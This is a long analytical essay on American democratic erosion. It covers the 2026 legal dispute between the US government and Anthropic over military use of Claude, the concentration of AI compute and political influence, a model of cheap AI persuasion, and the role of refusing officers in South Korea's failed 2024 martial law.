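In March 2026, V-Dem, the Sweden-based project whose data Treisman used, reported that the United States no longer qualified as a liberal democracy, for the first time in more than fifty years. V-Dem still classifies the country as an electoral democracy, one with real elections but weaker limits on the executive. Bright Line Watch asks experts to rate American democracy from 0 to 100, and the average rating fell from 67 just after the 2024 election to 55 in February 2025. In the title of its July 2026 report, Bright Line Watch asks whether there has been a "partial democratic rebound".

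Both ratings depend on the judgement of academics, who lean left and read much the same news. The political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argue that experts may have become more pessimistic without democracy getting worse. They looked at indicators that need less judgement, such as how often governments lose elections, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's defenders reply that such indicators miss a leader who weakens courts and the press long before he loses or cancels an election. Hungary supports both sides. Voters were still able to remove Orbán in an election, but an indicator based only on whether he could lose would have missed 16 years of favouritism.

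The ratings also cover only politics, so they would hardly change if a government left elections alone and gave tariff relief only to its friends. The orders and contracts are better evidence of the economic half of a reversion.

### The case so far against the test

Since 2025, no class of Americans has lost the legal right to vote, form a party or register a company. Some firms have lost fair treatment by the government, though the four that sued got it back. The second part of the test has a clearer answer, because the government has named both beneficiaries and targets in writing and at the highest level, whereas Hungarian officials mostly hid them behind general wording.

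Politics and the economy have both become less impersonal, but they remain open. A new chip company does not need Trump's permission to start, and most firms still pay the published tariff without negotiating. Large companies that depend on federal contracts, licences or merger approvals are more exposed. The administration has also taken measures against the AI company Anthropic in a dispute over military use of its models.

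The president commands the armed forces, but courts have restrained how he uses them at home, and the penalties on firms have involved money and access rather than force. Private violence is a separate risk. In January 2025 Trump granted clemency to about 1,500 people charged over the 2021 attack on the Capitol, some of whom had assaulted police officers. In the American South, attackers learned that they would go unpunished, and the violence continued. A pardon after prosecution is a weaker signal than no prosecution, but it could still encourage violence by people who think the president would approve.

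After less than two years, it is too early to call any of this lasting. The president elected in 2028 could revoke the orders on the first day in office and sell the shares. But a successor from either party would also inherit the golden share, the Intel stake and a record of companies that settled quickly under pressure. Whether that president gives up these powers will be better evidence of the strength of impersonal rules than whether Trump's party wins.

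## The US government and Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic is a frontier AI firm, meaning a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability available. In early 2026 it refused to let the US military use its Claude models without restriction. The Trump administration responded by trying to cut the company off from every federal agency and every private company that does business with the military. The conflict is an early test of whether the state or a frontier AI firm can force the other to give way.

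### Two restrictions in a contract

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the facts, most of them undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms forbade the military to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare.

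In autumn 2025 the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law did not cover the kinds of surveillance AI makes possible.

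In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. The rule was impersonal because it applied to all suppliers. There is also a good case for it, since voters can remove a president but not a company's managers, and a commander does not want to negotiate with a supplier during a battle. Emil Michael, the under secretary who handled the talks, said Anthropic had suggested that the department could call the company in real time to ask for an exception.

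Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and it could not alter or shut down a model that the military had installed. If the department broke the contract, Anthropic could only sue or withhold later models.

### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that Congress created to keep dangerous suppliers out of sensitive government systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions.

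Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump announced on social media that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed up to six months for a transition and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with it. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The formal designations followed on 3 March, under two laws.

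| Measure | What it restricted | Latest ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | Use of Claude by all federal agencies | California court found it unlawful retaliation |
| Hegseth's order | All business between military contractors and Anthropic | California court struck it down |
| Designation under a procurement law known as section 3252 | Anthropic's products in national security systems | California court struck it down |
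| Designation under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 | Anthropic's products in the department's supply chain | Appeals court in Washington upheld it |

Hegseth's order was potentially the most damaging. Amazon and Google provide Anthropic with specialised chips and data centres for training and running its AI models, and both also sell services to the military. Taken literally, the order would have made them choose between Anthropic and the military.

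Federal agencies began to comply within hours. The government's personnel office blocked Claude the same day, and State Department staff were told to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". Agencies evidently treated Trump's and Hegseth's posts as orders, though the Pentagon later argued in court that the posts had no legal standing, according to Axios' *Judge temporarily blocks Pentagon's ban on Anthropic* (2026).

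More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic to ask what the measures meant for them. One partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which is not a defence agency. Anthropic estimated that the full measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence-related customers, and several billion dollars in 2026. The government offered no evidence against this estimate.

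### Two courts disagree

Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts, because challenges to the 2018 act must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In California, Lin temporarily blocked the other measures on 26 March. The injunction took effect a week later (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Under it, the department could still lawfully stop using Claude and hire another supplier.

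In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. In his memorandum justifying the designation, Michael wrote that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before imposing the penalties.

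The designation under section 3252 also failed for other reasons. That law concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin found no evidence that Anthropic planned to do either. The department's rules required a risk assessment from its intelligence under secretary, but the assessment came from Michael, who was still negotiating the contract. He warned in his memorandum that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. After Anthropic showed that it had no access to installed models, the government argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Anthropic lost only its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, and parts of its case against agencies that had done little or nothing to carry out the ban.

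The D.C. Circuit was more willing to trust the department. In April, during the war with Iran, it refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 act while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reasoning that the company faced a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", whereas suspending the designation would have judges managing how the military obtained AI in wartime.

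On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a system in order to "deny" its use. Anthropic argued that this meant hostile acts such as espionage. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" as skilfully controlling something and "deny" as declining to allow it. Anthropic's conduct could therefore make it a supply chain risk even without a bad motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reports that the court also held that the designation resulted from Anthropic's refusal of the contract terms, not from its speech.

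Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the majority's reading makes a contractor a risk as soon as it is willing and able to enforce limits that the department considers unreasonable. Frazier (2026) also objects, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in court, warns that ordinary licence terms could now expose other suppliers to the same treatment.

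The courts disagreed partly because the two laws are worded differently, but they also drew opposite conclusions about why the government had acted. Lin tested whether the stated reasons were genuine, while the majority in Washington gave the department more deference on national security. Trump appointed both judges in that majority, and Joe Biden appointed Lin. But George H. W. Bush appointed Henderson, so party does not fully predict the votes.

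*Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the September ruling lets the Pentagon bar Claude from defence work and continue removing it from Pentagon systems. The ruling did not revive the wider bans that Lin had struck down. On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and they had not decided by 20 November. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argues that they will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

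### Security law or a penalty for disobedience

Supporters of the designation say the government is enforcing security law against an unreliable supplier. Thayer (2026) makes this case for the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that the military faces real uncertainty when a supplier it depends on keeps control over lawful uses of its technology. If this concern drove the government, we would expect it to treat any rival with similar restrictions the same way, and to do only what is needed to protect its own systems.

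On the other interpretation, the government was making a company's access to customers depend on obedience. In that case, it would accept the same technical risks from a rival that agreed to its terms, and its punishment of a company that refused them would extend to markets unrelated to defence.

The government's treatment of Anthropic's rivals only partly separates these explanations, because both predict that a company accepting the terms will keep its contracts. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff in a memo, later leaked, that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", but he was criticising a competitor. Hegseth had told Anthropic that no other supplier had raised the same concerns. Because no other company refused the terms, nobody can check whether the government would have punished a second company for refusing.

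The government conceded that Claude is no riskier to national security than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect. At the hearing in May, one of the judges who later ruled for the government called Claude "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. OpenAI's and Google's models are also black boxes, but the government did not designate them. Its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it no longer trusted the company.

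Losing trust in a supplier that insists on restrictions could justify replacing it in military systems, but it does not explain why a housing regulator had to stop using Claude or why a contractor could not buy it for civilian work. The government partly retreated in court. Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work outside the Department of War, and that the section 3252 designation would not stop them using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system. The government would be unlikely to allow that use if it feared sabotage.

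Officials also kept trying to work with Anthropic. On 4 March, the day after the designations, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement. In April the White House discussed working with the company on its new model, Mythos, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos. Lin thought this was incompatible with a real fear of sabotage. It is easier to reconcile with a fear that Anthropic would withhold something the military needed, since a government can distrust a supplier it depends on. But the department could have dealt with that fear by changing suppliers, and, as an article in Lawfare argues, it did not need extraordinary powers to end a contract.

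The security explanation is therefore plausible for the decision to remove Claude from military systems, but punishment explains the wider bans much better. The requirement that every supplier allow all lawful uses was an impersonal rule, yet the government enforced it with identity rules that named one company and applied far beyond the disputed contract.

### The Federal Trade Commission's investigation

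A later investigation seems so far to cover AI companies more generally. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported. It reportedly wanted documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios.

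OpenAI had made a deal with the Pentagon and still received a subpoena, so cooperating with the military evidently did not protect it from FTC investigation. Safety incidents and privacy are also ordinary subjects for a consumer protection agency. But an investigation that treats companies evenly at first can still lead to selective penalties, much as Louisiana's registrars gave everyone a literacy test and used it to exclude Black voters. The better evidence will be whether the FTC seeks similar penalties for similar conduct.

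### What it costs to refuse

The courts made refusal much cheaper for Anthropic, though not free. Suppose that a company would lose a contract worth *K* if it refused a demand, and that the government would also impose a wider penalty worth *P*. If the courts block that wider penalty with probability *q*, and legal costs are small, the company should refuse only when keeping its restrictions is worth more to it than

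*K* + (1 − *q*)*P*.

For illustration, suppose *K* is the $200 million agreement and *P* is $3 billion, in line with Anthropic's estimate of several billion. Refusal would cost $3.2 billion with no chance of help from the courts, $1.7 billion with an even chance, and $0.5 billion with a 90 percent chance. Courts cannot bring the cost below *K*, because the government may choose its suppliers. The D.C. Circuit's ruling effectively moves some of *P* into *K*, because it lets the department keep Claude out of contractors' defence work as well as its own.

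The speed of the injunction mattered as much as the final judgment. Lin blocked the wider bans within four weeks, whereas Hungary's Klubrádió waited about five years for a European court to rule in its favour. The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue grew in the spring of 2026, but by then the injunction was protecting the company. Nobody knows how many customers would have stayed if the bans had remained in force until August. A smaller company might not have survived even the four weeks, or been able to pay for two lawsuits at once.

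The government held the coercive power in this conflict. It could threaten prosecution, order agencies to stop buying and frighten private customers, while Anthropic could only refuse to sell. Refusing still gave Anthropic some leverage because the government wanted its model. An AI supplier can also put pressure on a customer by withholding the next version, which soon matters because the field advances so quickly. But this leverage lasts only while the company's models are better than what the government can get elsewhere.

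Anthropic's refusal did not stop the military from obtaining AI on the terms it wanted, because other companies were willing to supply it. Hegseth could tell Anthropic that he had many other vendors, whereas Wolfgang Kapp's 1920 coup in Germany failed partly because he could not replace the officials who refused to work for him. Restricting what the military does with AI would require most of the leading companies to refuse the same uses, and each could win business by allowing them.

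Some people at rival companies did see a common interest with Anthropic. Employees of OpenAI and Google supported it in court in a personal capacity, and several technology trade associations filed their own brief. Anthropic appeals to the same interest in its request for a rehearing, arguing that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (described in Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The employees and trade associations helped Anthropic contest the penalty, but no other supplier is known to have refused the contract terms that led to it.

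## AI firms and compute owners as a ruling coalition

Anthropic acted alone when it refused the Pentagon's terms. If AI firms could act together, they might bargain with a government as equals, or join a coalition that ruled alongside it.

### What membership requires

*Limited Access Orders in the Developing World* (North, Wallis and colleagues, 2007) describes a dominant coalition that includes everyone with enough access to violence to create disorder alone. Its members respect one another's privileges and limit who else may hold them.

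AI firms have no soldiers, but they could cause disorder by cutting off their services, and OpenAI has about a billion users. But a company that did this would lose its income and send its customers to its rivals, and a court could order it to honour its contracts. Data-centre owners have more of this power because OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computers they use. A chip maker has less immediate power because the chips it has already sold keep running.

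The industry could also cause disorder by failing. On 30 October 2026 the companies in the Nasdaq 100 index lost more than $1 trillion in value, partly because investors feared that technology firms were spending too much on AI. The economist Aleksandar Tomic told Fortune that "if these tech companies sneeze, the rest of the market would catch pneumonia". That risk to the wider market might lead the government to rescue the firms, but a firm can't easily threaten to fail, because it would have to ruin itself to carry out the threat.

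Ruling coalitions also include traders and priests, so AI firms could join one without having soldiers, but they would need an armed partner. Venice's merchants could limit access in their city without such a partner because they already controlled its forces.

The firms cooperate even when they compete. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent one entire data centre and part of another from its rival xAI, for up to $15 billion a year. Large technology companies also own growing shares of OpenAI and Anthropic, though not enough to control them. Siegler (2026), in *Increasingly, Big Tech Owns Big AI*, sees these stakes as a hedge in case the companies' own AI work falls behind. Amazon's stake, for instance, gives it a reason to want Anthropic to prosper. But these companies keep entering each other's markets, which they would not do if they respected each other's privileges.

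The firms' control over entry is also incomplete. Few companies can afford to train a frontier model, but anyone who raises the money may try, without needing a legal privilege. OpenAI and Anthropic both reached the frontier without owning large data centres. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first three months of 2026.

Still, both companies needed chips and money from much larger ones, which could have refused. Nvidia could likewise favour some buyers when chips are scarce, although it also depends on its buyers. Four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute.

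### Who owns the compute

Compute means the specialised chips and data centres that companies use to train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates who owned it at the end of 2025, measured in units equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. The world total was about 20 million units. Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) gives Epoch's rounded figures for the other large owners.

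| Owner | Compute (million H100 equivalents) | Share of world total | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 | 25% | 625 |
| Microsoft | 3.5 | 17.5% | 306 |
| Amazon | 2.5 | 12.5% | 156 |
| Meta | 2.25 | 11.25% | 127 |
| Oracle | 1.0 | 5% | 25 |
| All others | 5.75 | 28.75% | not known |

The five companies' combined share rose from 63 percent in early 2024 to 71 percent at the end of 2025. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips.

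The last column gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of concentration that sums the squared percentage shares. It runs from near zero, when there are many tiny owners, to 10,000 for a monopoly. The five companies contribute about 1,240. If none of the other owners is larger than Oracle, they can add at most 140 or so, so the total is between 1,240 and 1,380. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800, so compute ownership is only moderately concentrated by this measure.

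The result depends heavily on how the market is defined. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading AI developers used in December 2025, regardless of who owned it. OpenAI used 1.74 million units, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI lab 1.0 million and xAI 0.62 million. If these five are the whole market, the index is about 2,220, but the minimum for any five firms is 2,000. If the market is all the compute in the world, the five add only about 210 to the index.

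The index also treats every owner as independent, which would be wrong if they formed a coalition. If the five largest owners were counted as one, the index would be about 5,000, even with no change in anyone's share. The shares are also estimates. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that outside investors own part of some data centres, and that a company may rent out much of what it owns.

Concentration among users could rise quickly. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers used less than half of the world's working compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 percent. If their share started at 20 percent and rose by a third each year, it would reach about 80 percent within five years. This is an illustration, not a forecast, but Anthropic is still growing fast. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing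 by 4x per year* (You) reports that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026.

### Capital spending and political spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, plan to invest up to $828 billion in 2026 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*). That is close to the roughly $1 trillion the United States spends on defence. Amazon alone expects to spend $220 billion. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) finds that the four largest spenders invested over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 percent more than a year earlier.

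These sums keep most newcomers out, but they also make the firms more dependent on others. All five except Microsoft invested more in the third quarter than their operations brought in. They increasingly have to borrow or sell shares, so lenders and investors can restrain them. If private money ran out, a government could offer to rescue them in return for influence over what they build.

The industry's political spending is tiny by comparison. Leading the Future, a campaign group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, raised about $125 million in 2025. It opposes separate AI laws in each state, and its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored such a law. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

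Those two amounts do not cover the whole 2026 campaign, but together they equal less than 0.02 percent of the five companies' planned investment. The industry could therefore multiply its political spending many times and still spend only a small fraction of what it plans to invest. So far, it has given some of its money to opposing sides, which a coalition with a settled bargain would not do.

### Who controls whom

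Close ties between AI firms and a government could mean that the state controls the firms, that the firms control the state, or that they exchange protection for service. Technology executives' meeting with Trump at the White House in September 2026 is consistent with all three.

If the state is in control, companies will change their products or hand over shares after private demands from officials, and those that refuse will lose licences or customers. The orders against Anthropic and the government's stake in Intel are evidence of such pressure. If a company dropped a lawsuit it was winning, that would be further evidence.

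If the firms controlled the state, regulators who acted against a large AI company would lose their jobs or budgets, and investigations would stop no matter which party was in power. The firms would keep their privileges after a change of government, because the new leaders would depend on them as much as the old ones had.

In an exchange, a company might give the ruling party surveillance or campaign tools that it refused to sell to the opposition, and the government might in return keep the company's competitors out of the market. This is the closest of the three to the bargain in a limited access order, since each side would lose by breaking it. The favours and services should start and stop together, as state advertising and friendly news coverage did in Hungary. They should also move to other firms when a new party takes office.

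The American evidence so far mostly fits a state that can put heavy pressure on individual firms but does not fully control them. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon was an exchange, but that alone does not make it a ruling bargain, since an ordinary purchase is also an exchange. It would look more like a ruling bargain if the government had also shut out OpenAI's competitors or spared OpenAI the Federal Trade Commission's subpoena.

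### Thresholds, approvals and a leaked bill

AI law could give the largest firms the control over entry that they now lack. The outcome depends largely on whether companies must meet a general standard or ask an official for permission.

The main state laws set general standards for large developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. It covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will also require a yearly independent audit from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

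A revenue threshold is an impersonal rule that protects newcomers, because they do not have to comply until they are large. It can still favour the biggest firms slightly. If an audit cost $5 million, a company that had just reached the threshold would pay 1 percent of its revenue, while Anthropic, whose revenue was running at about $45 billion a year by May 2026, would pay about 0.01 percent. This difference is a reason to keep compliance costs low, but it would hardly stop a company from entering the market.

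Requiring approval for each firm or model would be riskier. An official could favour a company by approving its model in a week and leaving a rival's application unanswered for a year. American officials already have this kind of discretion over licences to sell advanced chips to China. Published criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal would make an approval system more impersonal. Researchers could then check whether political donors got faster answers, much as they checked whether donors were favoured in the tariff exemptions of Trump's first term.

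In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would not require evaluators of AI models to have a licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it.

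The bill does not look like an attempt to keep competitors out, because a new company would not need permission to release a model. Requiring the government to go to court would make it harder for officials to punish one firm, a danger Anthropic knew well, but it could also delay action against a dangerous model, including one of Anthropic's own. Overriding state laws would remove regulators that the president does not control.

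It is also worrying that a company was privately drafting the law that would govern it. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) questions whether regulation alone can prevent concentrated power, partly because AI companies have so much political influence. The leaked bill gives this view some support. But critics could attack the bill as soon as they saw it, and Anthropic partly gave way, which is how open politics is supposed to restrain a lobbyist.

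### What cheaper persuasion does to a ruling elite

Unlike earlier industries, AI firms may also be able to offer politicians a cheap way to change voters' minds. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky 2025) models how an elite that needs majority support would use it.

In each period, the elite prefers one of two policies, 0 or 1, depending on circumstances, and it cannot know in advance which it will prefer next. A share *p* of the public supports policy 1. The elite can carry out policy 1 if *p* is at least one half, and policy 0 if *p* is at most one half. Getting its preferred policy is worth *H*. The elite can spend resources to change *p*, but each further step costs more than the last. Opinion then stays where it is until someone spends resources to move it again.

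Suppose that *H* is 1 and that moving opinion by *x* costs *kx*², the form Kunievsky uses in his simulations. If 90 percent of the public supports policy 1 and the elite wants policy 0, the elite has to lower support by 0.4, to 50 percent. When *k* is 25, this costs 25 × 0.4² = 4, which is more than *H*, so an elite that considers only the current period will not try. If AI reduces *k* to 4, the cost falls to 0.64, which is less than *H*, and the elite goes ahead.

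A single elite stops moving public opinion at an even split, because going further would cost more and the elite may want the other policy next time. Kunievsky proves that the elite never moves opinion away from an even split, and that it moves opinion there faster as persuasion becomes cheaper. He calls this polarisation, which in the model means only that the public is closely divided, not that people hate one another.

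The result changes when two elites with opposite preferences take turns in power. The elite in office may want a large majority for its policy, so that reversing that majority is not worthwhile for its rival. In the two-period model, the rival will move opinion by less than √(*H*/*k*).

| Cost of persuasion, *k* | Furthest the rival will move opinion | Majority that is safe from the rival |
|---|---|---|
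| 25 | 20 points | 70% |
| 10 | 32 points | 82% |
| 4 | 50 points | 100% |

Below 4, no majority is safe, and in Kunievsky's long-run simulations cheap persuasion then leads both elites to move public opinion back towards an even split. Competition therefore gives the public only limited protection, because it prevents one side from locking in its view but both sides keep manipulating the public.

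Kunievsky assumes that both elites face the same persuasion costs. The danger to open access would be greater if AI firms gave their best tools only to the government. An incumbent with a cost parameter *k* of 4 could raise support from 50 to 70 percent at a cost of 0.16. For a rival that later took office with a *k* of 25, reversing this would cost 1, which is all it could gain. Kunievsky does not examine this case, but the same arithmetic suggests that unequal access to persuasion matters more than its average cost.

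The model shows what elites would want to do but does not measure how well AI persuades people. It also leaves out voters who learn to distrust the messages, and newspapers or opposition parties that answer them between elections. Such voters, newspapers and parties could make persuasion much less effective than the model assumes, unless the government has silenced them.

### Downloadable models

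An opposition party could avoid depending on a hostile AI company by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own computers. The developer cannot take back downloaded copies. Chinese companies make the best of these models, but The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the French company Mistral had released one called Large 4, with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

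Amazon followed in December with Ergo. It passed 65 percent of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85 percent, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so the release also shows that the compute owners are far from united.

Vincent and colleagues warn that open models may not spread power if the best closed models stay ahead or if using the open ones takes a lot of capital. Storing a trillion parameters at one byte each takes about 1,000 gigabytes of memory, or at least 13 H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. A company or political party can rent that many. Serving millions of people would take far more, and the largest data-centre owners would be the obvious ones to rent from.

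Governments can also restrict open models. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. They recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They also want more American open models, which would preserve some competition. A ban that covered all open models, or exempted only approved companies, would limit competition much more.

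Two works treat whether AI concentrates power as a matter of choice. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), an essay by an AI safety researcher, compares today's AI to the large, expensive computers of the 1960s, before personal computers spread. It warns that power could become concentrated by default this time, because better AI has so far required ever larger data centres. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democratic countries and keeping the best models available to many parties.

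### Rivalry, electricity, courts and force

Rivalry between the leading firms is probably the strongest obstacle to a coalition now, but it could weaken quickly. If some firms can't pay for their data centres, stronger companies may buy them, or the government may decide which ones to save. Shared ownership and rental contracts would make it easier for the remaining firms to cooperate.

Dependence on electricity should last longer. OpenAI's computers drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes. A company cannot hide a facility on that scale, and the facility needs permits, power lines and the tolerance of its neighbours. Firms can rely less on the public grid by building their own power stations, as xAI did with gas turbines in Memphis, but the stations still need fuel and permission to operate.

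AI firms also rely on courts to enforce their leases, loans and patents. This gives them a strong interest in impartial law, as Anthropic's lawsuits show. But if the courts lost their independence, the firms would have to turn to ministers to protect their data centres, which could give them a reason to seek privileges.

AI firms lack armed force, so it is very unlikely that they could rule on their own. But this does little to prevent them from making a deal with the government, which already has an army and police. The firms would contribute only what officials could not easily get elsewhere, so their bargaining power would depend on how few firms could supply it.

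## South Korea in December 2024, and what changes when machines replace soldiers

An army and a police force give a government far more coercive power than any AI company has, but only while the people in them obey. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, tried to use both to shut down parliament and failed within hours. South Korea had been a democracy since 1987, longer than Weimar Germany or Hungary had been when their governments began to dismantle democracy.

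### The orders and the vote

The opposition held a majority in the National Assembly, where it had cut Yoon's budget and repeatedly tried to impeach his officials. At 22:27 Yoon declared martial law on television. The decree that followed banned political activity, including the Assembly's. But under the constitution a majority of the Assembly's 300 members could end martial law, so Yoon had to keep them from voting.

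The Constitutional Court described Yoon's orders in its April 2025 ruling, translated in *SPECIAL NOTE*. Yoon told the defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, to send troops to the Assembly, and he phoned the national police chief six times. The chief ordered a complete blockade. Kim had the military's security agency, the Defense Counterintelligence Command, look for 14 people it might arrest, including the Assembly's speaker and the party leaders. Yoon also suspected election fraud, and troops entered the National Election Commission, where they took the phones of staff on duty and filmed the computer systems.

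The speaker and many other members got past the blockade by climbing over the walls, some with help from citizens, according to Asia Business Daily's *Political Turmoil in Korea on the 11th*. Special forces broke windows and entered the main building at 00:36, while people inside barricaded the doors. The forces' commander, Kwak Jong-keun, later testified that Yoon had told him over a secure phone to "drag out the people inside", according to The Korea Times (2025). Kim Yong-hyun said the order had referred to *yowon* (personnel), not *uiwon* (lawmakers). The Constitutional Court found that Yoon had given the order because he thought too few members had arrived to hold the vote.

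At 01:02 the 190 members in the chamber, 18 of them from Yoon's own party, voted unanimously to end martial law. The troops began to leave within minutes, and the cabinet lifted the decree at about 04:30.

### Who refused what

At his confirmation hearing three months before the December 2024 declaration of martial law, Kim Yong-hyun had dismissed talk of martial law by asking whether the military would follow such an order. When the order came, parts of the military did not follow it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won 2025) collects most of the cases below.

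| Person | Order or request | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Colonel Kim Moon-sang | Let the helicopters cross Seoul's airspace | Refused three times, which delayed them by 40 minutes |
| Colonel Yoon Bi-na and six other legal officers | Approve the seizure of election servers | Objected that it was illegal |
| Lieutenant Colonel Ryu Ga-young, legal officer | Help the Army's 1st Corps join the operation | Advised that the order was illegal, and the corps sent no troops |
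| Colonel Cho Sung-hyun | Remove lawmakers from the Assembly | Told follow-up troops to wait on the far side of a bridge |
| Hong Jang-won, deputy intelligence chief | Help arrest politicians | Did not help |
| Cho Ji-ho, national police chief | Blockade the Assembly and arrest lawmakers | Blockaded it but arrested nobody |
| Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-keun | Remove lawmakers from the Assembly | Passed the order to his officers |

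Most of the objectors were colonels or lieutenant colonels, while the generals above them largely went along. Prosecutors allege that this was partly by design, and that the head of the Counterintelligence Command, Yeo In-hyung, had blocked the promotion of generals who opposed martial law, according to Financial News. A president can choose a few dozen loyal generals, but he can't vet everyone they command.

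### Reluctance, poor planning and resistance

The airspace refusals probably mattered most. The helicopters reached the Assembly at about 23:40. Without the delay, they would have landed around 23:00, two hours before the vote, when far fewer members could have been inside. Kim Moon-sang turned them away because those requesting clearance would not say clearly why the helicopters needed to fly. He was applying a procedure, and software could refuse a flight in the same way.

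Bad planning also helped martial law fail. Yoon announced it before his troops were in place, and the police chief had received the plan on a single sheet of paper (Financial News). The court that convicted Yoon of insurrection in February 2026 found that the plan was not very precise, that he had tried to limit physical force, and that the troops had carried almost no live ammunition, according to Financial News' *"Insurrection Ringleader" Yoon Suk Yeol Given Life at First Trial* (2026). Won credits the soldiers for not firing a shot, but by the court's findings, some of their restraint came from their superiors.

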